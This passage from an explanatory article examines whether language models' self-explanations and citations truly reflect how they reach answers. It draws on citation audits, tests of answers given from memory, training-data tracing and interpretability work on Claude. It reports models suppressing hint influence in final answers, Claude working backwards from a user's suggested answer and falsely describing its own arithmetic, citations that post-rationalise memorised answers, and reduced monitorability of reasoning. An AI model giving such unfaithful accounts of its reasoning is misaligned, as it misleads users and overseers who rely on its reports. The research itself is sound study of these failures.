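Successful prediction also doesn't prove that an explanation gives the true cause. As in Rudin's COMPAS example, a self-explanation can include a factor that is only correlated with the real cause.

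### Self-explanations compared with attribution

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* used the same kind of test to compare self-explanations with attribution scores put into words. A model answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted the first model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

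| Explanation given to the predictor | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Highest-scoring word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Explanations written after the answer helped much less than chains of thought, and less than pointing to the sentence with the highest attribution score. Having another language model rewrite the attribution results as smoother prose added only 1.7 to 2.4 points.

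Much of the advantage of chains of thought seems to come from the facts they contain about the passage. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would not give a founding date for the Eastern office. A careful reader of the passage could have noticed the omission without knowing anything about the model.

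To test this, the study used one model's chain of thought to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama. The study covers one dataset and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A language model made the predictions, so people might benefit differently.

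### Training models to explain themselves better

Doi and colleagues used their measurements to build training examples. In each example, the correct explanation was the word whose removal had most lowered the probability of the model's own label. After training on 50,000 of these, Tulu-2 7B named a word whose removal changed its label on 30% of new messages, up from 12%. That is not far below the 34.2% they had found for the most influential words.

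Training did not help on every task. The same model's score for naming a word fell from 24.8% to 19.9% when it sorted news stories by topic. The larger Tulu-2 13B, trained to name words in messages about feelings, improved by 7.2 points when judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 4.4 points on news topics. Models trained instead to rewrite the text, by blanking out a word or changing it to flip the label, did not improve reliably on new tasks.

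The gains carried over between styles of explanation. A model trained to name the decisive word also became better at rewriting a sentence to change the label. This suggests that it learned something more general than how to give one kind of explanation. But all these tasks involve choosing a label, and most of the explanations changed only one word.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, worked with full-sentence explanations of multiple-choice answers. They used attribution to score how much each word of the question contributed to the answer, and then how much it contributed to the explanation. If the same words ranked high for both, they counted the explanation as consistent with the answer. They measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation:

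ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² ÷ (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words, and dᵢ is the difference between word i's rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite rankings give −1.

On one set of common-sense questions, Llama-3.1-8B wrote five explanations for each answer. When measured with LIME scores, the correlation averaged 0.32 for the best of the five and 0.05 for the worst. The researchers then trained models to prefer the best explanation to the worst, which improved the match without making the answers less accurate. The gains carried over to other sets of questions.

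But the gains did not carry over between attribution methods. A model trained to do well on LIME's scores did not also do well on scores from a version of integrated gradients. If training had made the explanations more faithful in general, we would hope to see both scores improve. It may instead have taught the model to score well on one method.

Even if an explanation depended on the same words as the answer, that would not make it true. ChatGPT's answer and its explanation about calcium channels could both depend on "Paxlovid" and "verapamil", and the explanation could still give a reason that had no part in producing the answer.

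### What newer models have changed

Larger and newer models do not reliably explain themselves better. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became more useful for prediction as Qwen 3 models grew, but they found no clear trend with size among the commercial models. More reasoning also brought only limited improvement. In Young's tests of open models, a model's family and training method were better predictors of whether it acknowledged hints than its parameter count was.

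In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable.

A model's final answer may leave out an influence that its chain of thought mentions. In a keyword search, Young found signs that models acknowledged a hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence of hints and suppress it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that reasoning texts are longer and so have more room to mention a hint in passing. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will often not learn that the hint played a part.

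## Do citations let a user check an answer?

A chatbot's explanation of its answer comes from the same model as the answer, but a citation can lead to a page that someone else wrote. If a chatbot answers that Paxlovid and verapamil interact and links to Paxlovid's official label, a patient can open the label and look for the warning herself.

The label gives her evidence for the statement, but it may have nothing to do with why the model wrote it. The model may have learned in training that the two drugs interact, then linked to a page that happens to agree.

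### How a chatbot produces citations

Most systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the most common setup, which *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes, software splits the source texts into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can find the chunks closest in meaning to the user's question. It puts those chunks into the prompt, each with an identifier.

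The prompt also contains instructions. One example, from *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how the way documents are presented affects which ones a model cites, is to answer "using only the provided source snapshots" and to cite a source for every factual sentence. The model then generates the source identifiers one token at a time, as it does the words, and this process does not ensure that an identifier matches the passage that shaped the sentence.

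Other systems add citations after the answer is written. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe systems in which the model answers from memory and a search then finds pages to match. Some models do read retrieved passages before answering, but their citations come from a separate search. Citations added afterward cannot show how the model reached its answer, but the reader sees the same numbered links either way.

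### Counting statements and counting citations

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define two measures of citation support:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" counts every statement about the outside world as needing support, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

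Here is an invented answer with five statements and six citations to four pages, A to D:

| Statement | Citations | What the pages contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paxlovid contains ritonavir. | A, B, D | All three list ritonavir as an ingredient. |
| Ritonavir slows the breakdown of verapamil. | B, C | B: ritonavir blocks CYP3A4. C: CYP3A4 breaks down verapamil. |
| Together, the drugs can lower blood pressure too far within an hour. | D | A warning about blood pressure, but no time. |
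| Most patients can safely take both at half the usual dose. | none | |
| A course of Paxlovid lasts five days. | none | |

Only the first two statements have full support, so recall is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. The three citations for the first statement and the two that jointly support the second count towards precision, which is therefore 5 ÷ 6 = 83%. The chatbot's developer could truthfully advertise that five in six citations help support their statements, although three of the five statements lack full support.

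Recall can also be higher than precision. Suppose page A gives the length of a course, and the software attaches all four pages to every statement. Recall rises to 60%, but only 6 of the 20 citations count, so precision falls to 30%.

Neither measure weights statements by importance. The patient would act on the statement about half doses, but a missing citation there counts the same as one missing for the length of the course. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cites sources for the book's title and the word "novel", but not for "three months".

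### What the audits found

Liu and colleagues audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. They gave each system 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and 34 people judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 68.7% for Perplexity to 11.1% for YouChat.

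The judges found answers more helpful when they came from systems with lower citation precision (a correlation of −0.96). This correlation is based on only four averages, one for each system, so it is weak evidence of a general rule. But Liu and colleagues give a plausible explanation. Copying from a page makes a citation accurate even if the copied text doesn't address the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

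Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford built SourceCheckup, which uses a language model to write medical questions, split the tested models' answers into statements and check each statement against its cited sources. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the checking model agreed with the consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other. An early version covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources.

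*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, summarises the later results, which found that working links did not ensure fully supported answers, even from models with retrieval. Full support is hard to achieve in a long answer. If each of ten statements independently has a 90% chance of being supported, all ten will be supported only about 35% of the time.

*Google's AI Overviews.* Two audits from 2026 examine the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April and got 7,583 overviews. They used another language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and check each claim against the cited pages. In this check, 11% of the claims lacked adequate support. Of all the claims, 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers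 could collect, and for another 4.1% the pages contradicted the claim or each other. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

Health questions produced much worse results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 of them to Google in September. A classifier checked 12,175 cited statements and judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of them. In a sample of 100 statements, it had disagreed with human checkers on 19 and been too strict on 16 of those. The researchers therefore estimate the true figure at 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). One statement advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages recommended this.

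The 47.1% leaves out 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. If we count those as failures, as citation recall does, the figure drops to about 33%.

The two audits checked citations differently and used different questions, so their results don't show that Google's citations got worse between April and September. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages cited for that statement. A claim supported only by a page cited elsewhere in the overview would pass the first check but fail the second. One audit used trending searches, about half of them about sports, and the other used health questions that averaged 44 words.

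Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. An overview's accuracy had almost no correlation with how well its citations supported its statements (ρ = 0.01). On accuracy and completeness combined, overviews without citations scored 40.4% and those with citations 39.2%. Gemini may have relied mostly on what it learned in training, or Google's system may have found the citations after writing the answer. The audit doesn't show which explanation is right, but well-supported statements in these overviews are not a sign that the overview as a whole is good medical advice.

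Deep research agents run many searches and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on such reports. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the share of claims that the cited page supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers, who work at the consultancy PwC, used their own agent, so commercial products may do better or worse.

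More searching made this worse. When the researchers raised the limit on the agent's actions, such as searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Part of the problem may be the researchers' strict rule that a citation at the end of a passage applied to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it was there only to support the last one.

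Results vary widely between tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. In Onweller and colleagues' test, a reader who checked only that a link led to a page about the right drug would have missed most of the errors.

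A page that supports a statement can still be a poor source, and some cited pages may come from a language model. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, mentions a study in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but when the label is right, a user who follows the citation is checking the model's answer against other AI-generated text.

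### Answers from memory with a fitting source

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions: the document was among those the model retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. Audits of citation support check only the second. Suppose a model generates the statement that Berlin is the capital of Germany from its training, then cites a retrieved passage that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalisation*. The citation is correct, and it looks the same as one from a model that drew the answer from the passage.

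They tested for it with Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The test had four steps:

1. The model answered real Google queries, using five Wikipedia passages for each, and cited the passages.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage.
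3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited that passage for the phrase.

A bare phrase is not evidence, so a model that chooses citations for their content should not cite a passage just because the phrase was added to it. When the researchers added the phrase to a random passage, Command R+ cited that passage in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% for passages the model had rated relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had already cited for something else.

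Command R+ cited 57% of the altered passages of one kind. The paper's abstract presents this figure as a share of citations, but it doesn't show that more than half of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The 57% is also harder to interpret than the 12%, because a relevant passage about large penguins might reasonably seem to support "Emperor penguin" once it contains those words.

The experiment is better evidence of how the model picks citations than of where its answers come from. A model could take "Emperor penguin" from the right passage and also cite any other passage that contains the words. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal computation of Llama-3.1-8B and likewise concluded that whether the model cites depends heavily on shallow cues, such as matching names.

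*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests more directly whether an answer came from memory, by replacing a fact in every retrieved passage that contains it. For example, if the passages gave 2021 as the year Paxlovid was first authorised, a researcher could change it to 2019. A model that still answered 2021 would be relying on memory. The study tested six small models. In the four with at least 3 billion parameters, 8% to 20% of the classified claims came from memory, and 89% to 100% of those still had a citation.

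In that test, anyone who opened the cited passage would have found a different value from the one in the answer. In ordinary use, the passage may well agree with what the model learned in training, and then the reader can't tell which of the two the answer came from.

This hardly matters to a patient who has one question and finds the answer on a reliable page, but it matters more to a hospital whose chatbot retrieves from its own drug leaflets. If the hospital corrects a leaflet, a model that uses the leaflets will change its answer, while a model that answers from memory may repeat the old answer and cite the corrected leaflet for it. The hospital can check whether its model uses the leaflets by altering or removing passages and asking again, much as ContextCite does. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores the influence of passages on an answer separately from whether the answer is correct and whether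 the citations are the expected ones.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

When a model answers from memory, the source is somewhere in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches that data for the answer's exact wording. It works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes its training data public. One of these models has training data of 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

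To make the search fast, the developers sorted every position in the data by the text that follows it. The software can then find a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary, by repeatedly halving the range in which it could be. For 4.6 trillion positions, that takes about 42 halvings. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data, then keeps the most unusual ones. It judges this by multiplying how common each token is:

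probability of a phrase = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × p(token 3) × …

Long phrases with rare words get the lowest probabilities. The tool keeps 23 phrases from an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the developers' speed test, and retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase. This took 4.46 seconds on average. The search runs on ordinary processors, but the developers needed 40 terabytes of fast storage for the index.

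In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in training documents, and the user could follow a link to an original web page and judge how reliable it was.

Jiacheng Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a citation or as the cause of the answer. The model may have learned the fact from a page with different wording, which an exact search would miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this problem in computer code. After the researchers changed the names in longer snippets, only short fragments still matched. Many documents shared those fragments, so OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first.

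*Influence functions* are meant to estimate the causal effect of a training document. One way to write the effect of a document z on an answer is:

influence of z = log P(answer | model trained with z) − log P(answer | model trained without z)

Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without z, and repeating that for every document of interest. Influence functions instead estimate it from gradients, which measure how small changes to the parameters would affect the model's output. If articles reporting no interactions for *other* drugs had a large influence on ChatGPT's reply about Paxlovid, that would support the guess that the model had picked up a tendency to give this answer. An exact search might find the reply's wording in the same articles, but it couldn't show whether they had influenced the reply.

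The estimates take a lot of computation and are often unreliable. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues consider influence functions intractable for training data with trillions of tokens. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found them fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. Even a perfect estimate would handle repetition as badly as leave-one-out attribution does. If a thousand leaflets contain the same warning, each gets almost no influence.

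*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of attribution method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the influence of particular data.

Users of most commercial models can't trace answers in either way. Companies often keep their training data secret, and influence functions also require access to the parameters. Publishing the parameters isn't enough, since an engineer who downloads a Llama model still doesn't have the text Meta trained it on. OpenAI or Google could run a tool like OLMoTrace, whose core software is free to use, on their own training data and show users the matches, but this could expose copyrighted text and personal information.

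## Can looking inside the model supply the missing explanation?

Even a complete list of the training documents behind ChatGPT's reply about Paxlovid would not show how the model computed it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of that computation. Researchers look for the internal parts that cause an output, then change those parts and see whether the output changes as they predicted, so the evidence doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself.

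### Finding the parts and changing them

Single neurons are hard to interpret because they typically respond to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to reproduce what a language model's neurons do. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, made by their employer, Anthropic, the second network had 30 million units, about 235 of which were active at any one token. A researcher reads passages that activate a unit and gives the unit a label such as "Texas". The researchers call these units "features", although in feature attribution that word means a part of the input.

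Software then calculates how much each active feature s adds to a later feature t:

contribution of s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The contributions to t add up to its total input. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the contributions as arrows, and it runs from the words of the prompt to one token of the answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". But the "Texas" features might have been active only because Texas often comes up in text about Dallas, without affecting the answer. The graph also describes the second network, which may work differently from Claude.

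To test this, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features inside Claude and activated "California" features, which they had found with a question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation, because swapping features that merely accompanied the answer should have left it unchanged. The graph also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

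Interventions can also mislead. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried their changes at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect, and they often changed a whole group of features at once. A successful intervention shows that the group matters in roughly the expected way, but it doesn't confirm the much finer detail in the graph.

### What Claude does with 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. Lindsey and colleagues found two paths at work:

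1. One path estimates. It treats the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60 and arrives at "near 92".
2. The other path works out the last digit. It has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and this feature promotes answers that end in 5.
3. The two results combine. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced the "95" in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before.

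Claude's explanation is partly right, since 6 + 9 does determine the last digit. But the trace shows an estimate where the explanation describes carrying a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add by whatever method made the right number more probable.

This arithmetic example shows that a model's explanation of its own answer can be false even when the answer is correct and nobody has planted a hint. Tests that use only the model's text would struggle to detect this. A single example can't show how often such explanations are false.

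The same method can show how a user's hint affects a model's reasoning. In the trigonometry problem where the user suggested that the answer was 4, Claude had to find a cosine and multiply it by 5. The trace showed Claude working backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and then writing 0.8 as the cosine. In a second problem, Claude had to take the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed that it did the calculation, using the square root of 64. Changing the suggested answer changed the reasoning in the first problem but not the result of the second. However, the researchers already suspected what they would find, and their graphs could not show why the model had used the hint at all.

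### Why a model invents an answer about a familiar name

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replied that it had no record of Michael Batkin when asked the same question about him. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Familiar names activate "known answer" features, which suppress the default, but Batkin's name doesn't activate them, so the model declines to answer.

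When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. The mechanism also failed without their interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

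The mechanism therefore responds to whether a name is familiar, and a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. Another guess about the Paxlovid reply is that recognising "verapamil", a common drug name, was enough to produce an answer even though the model knew nothing about the combination. Nobody outside OpenAI can run that trace on ChatGPT to check this, and ChatGPT may work differently from Claude.

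The explanation of how Claude handles known names is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers often had to activate features far more strongly than normal to see an effect.

### Turning internal states into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that translates a model's internal state into a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

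lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J h))

Here h is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. J describes how small changes in h affect the model's final layer, at that token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. W turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and norm keeps the scale constant. The highest-scoring tokens show which words this internal state tends to make the model write, now or later.

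For example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before Claude answered. When they replaced the "Soccer" part of the internal state with the "Rugby" part, Claude answered "Rugby". The method partly guarantees this result, because the lens picks out states by their effect on what the model writes. A harder test is whether the same states affect reasoning that the model never writes down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the readout. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

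The researchers also built representations of concepts without using the lens. They split each one into a part that a few J-lens words could express and a remainder, then swapped the parts separately:

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest answers when asked to name one | Predicted answer becomes the likeliest in two-step questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The J-lens words themselves | 88% | 60% |
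| The part J-lens words can express | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

The expressible part accounted for only about 6–7% of the representation's variance in the naming test and 10–15% in the two-step questions, but it had most of the effect. When the researchers stopped the remainder from acting through J-lens words later in the computation, the remainder's effect fell from 28% to 6%.

This is good evidence that a model's report can depend on the internal state it describes, and it weakens Sarkar's case that self-explanations have no access to how the model works. In a further test, the researchers asked Claude to report a "thought" that they might have planted. When they planted "lightning", Claude usually named it at the right point in its reply and did not mention it earlier. But when they began Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected a planted thought, Claude's most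 likely next word was "elephant", which they had not planted. The lens had shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question. So Claude's reports reflected something inside it, though it could still be wrong about where it came from.

Much of the model's processing doesn't pass through these words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout during every task, so anyone who relied on the readout alone would have thought it mattered for the continuation too.

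A concept's absence can also mislead. Claude could break lines of text at about the right width even though no numbers appeared in the readout. If "ritonavir" were missing from a readout of the Paxlovid question, that would be a reason for suspicion but not proof that the model had not used the ingredient.

The distinction may help explain the addition example. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, but nothing about how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. If models can report only what passes through such words, they may be able to state their intermediate results truthfully while making up the method.

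The lens has other weaknesses. It handles only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Swapping one country, month, animal or number for another gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's staff studying Anthropic's models, although *J-Space*, a Hugging Face blog article, reproduces a small example on an open model.

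### How much a trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those examples, they describe only a small fraction of what the model does.

The second network imitates the original imperfectly. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, its reconstruction error was 21.7%. The best imitation of a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half the test prompts. That test left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. To study a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms.

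The method also takes self-attention as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the text after "(B)" but didn't show how the model picked out 1945. A question about two drugs could have the same problem, because the model has to connect two names several words apart.

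A trained person can usually understand the main points of a graph in one to two hours, and testing them takes longer. Each graph explains one token, so tracing every token of a hundred-token answer would take 100 to 200 hours. Most tokens would not be worth tracing, but someone would have to choose the ones that are. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates a few hours of work for prompts of only tens of words, and suggests that AI may help with longer ones.

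All of this requires access to the model's parameters. In May 2025, Anthropic released software for tracing popular models whose parameters are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work. A hospital that uses a closed model would still have to rely on the company that made it.

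### Does a mechanism amount to understanding?

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that findings of this kind reveal forms of understanding in models. In their view, a model understands a concept when it has an internal feature that connects the concept's many appearances. It understands the state of the world when it links such features into facts and keeps track of changes. Its understanding is more principled when it finds a mechanism that connects many facts, so it no longer needs to memorise each one. They add that understanding in models differs greatly from human understanding, partly because models run several mechanisms side by side.

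Claude's addition features fit the third description fairly well. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where Claude had to predict the year of a journal's volume 36. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. A memorised table of sums written with plus signs would not explain why these features affect the year Claude predicts in a reference list.

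Someone who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience will object to using the word for a model, and the experiments can't settle that dispute. A general mechanism gives users some reason to expect right answers to new questions, but only to questions the mechanism handles. For example, features that add numbers well are no evidence that the model has a mechanism for working out which drugs affect which enzymes.

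### Would a true account show that the answer is right?

A doctor could use a trace to learn which diagnosis was behind a model's suggestion, but she would need her own training to judge whether that diagnosis was right. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked Claude which other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The trace showed features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question had not named. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude's most likely suggestion became loss of appetite, which fits gallbladder disease. Lindsey and colleagues say their method is not a reason to trust medical answers without an expert.

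Experts may not be able to interpret the trace either. Claude suggested asking a man with signs of heart failure about chest pain. Features for a blocked heart artery contributed to this suggestion, but the symptoms in the question had barely activated them. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

A true account of how a model reached its answer can be less useful to a patient with no training than a false one. Anyone can follow Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 and confirm that 36 + 59 is 95, even though Claude didn't add the numbers that way. Claude actually combined an estimate, "near 92", with the fact that the sum ends in 5. That method works only if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum, and the patient has no way of knowing whether it is.

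A trace of the Paxlovid reply might show that nothing about ritonavir or liver enzymes had contributed to the answer. That would be a good reason to ask a pharmacist. If the trace showed that both had contributed, the answer would deserve more confidence, but the model could still have reasoned correctly from a false fact it had learned.

Patients might benefit from traces without seeing them. A developer could run thousands of questions with known answers and count how often the model is wrong when it recognises the names but few facts about them contribute to its answer. If that pattern predicted errors, the chatbot could show a warning whenever it occurred.

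## Do explanations help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones?

A warning about a pair of drugs protects patients only if they act on it, and the same goes for any other explanation. To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers show people a mixture of right and wrong answers from an AI system. They count how often people accept the right answers, how often they accept the wrong ones, and how many of the final decisions are correct. A decision is correct when someone accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so:

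correct decisions = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W)

Here p is the share of the system's answers that are right, R is the share of right answers that people accept, and W is the share of wrong answers they accept.

As an invented example, suppose explanations raise R from 75% to 90% and W from 40% to 70%. Each sum below adds the right answers people accept to the wrong answers they reject, which gives their number of correct decisions per 100 answers.

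| Accuracy of the model | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right 80 times in 100 | 60 + 12 = 72 | 72 + 6 = 78 |
| Right 50 times in 100 | 37.5 + 30 = 67.5 | 45 + 15 = 60 |

In both rows, people respond to the explanations in the same way, by accepting more answers. With these numbers, this leads to more correct decisions whenever the model is right more than two times in three. An experimenter who tested only the better model would report that explanations improve decisions, although people now accept 14 wrong answers instead of 8. The same people would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every answer without reading it.

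The problem shows up in the gap between R and W, which measures how much more readily people accept right answers than wrong ones. In this example, the gap shrinks from 35 points to 20. An explanation that helps people tell right from wrong widens the gap, but one that only persuades them can shrink it while still increasing the number of correct decisions.

### What experiments with classifiers had shown

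*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system, often a classifier. In some of these experiments, people did better with explanations than without. But the system was much more accurate than the people, and the two together never did better than the system alone. Fok and Weld suspect that the explanations may have led people to trust the system blindly, as in the first row of the table.

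DARPA's user studies compared people's decisions with and without explanations. A harder standard is *complementary performance*, which requires the person and the system together to do better than either alone. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with people judging the sentiment of reviews and answering logic questions. The teams met the standard, but according to Fok and Weld, they also met it when people saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped. The explanations did make people agree with the system more, whether or not it was right.

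### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually give supporting details with their answers without being asked, whereas a classifier gives only a label and someone has to add the explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call these details an explanation of the answer, without assuming that they describe how the model reached it.

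In June 2024, researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9. They were about as confident when they accepted a wrong answer (6.15 on a scale of 1 to 7) as when they accepted a right one (5.97).

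The participants then retried the same questions with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They changed only 3 of their 47 answers. Their confidence rose in 19 cases, fell in 8 and stayed the same in 20.

Checking sources seemed to help more. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant who had believed its answer noticed the mistake after looking at the sources. Across both rounds, people overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, including 7 times when they had checked sources.

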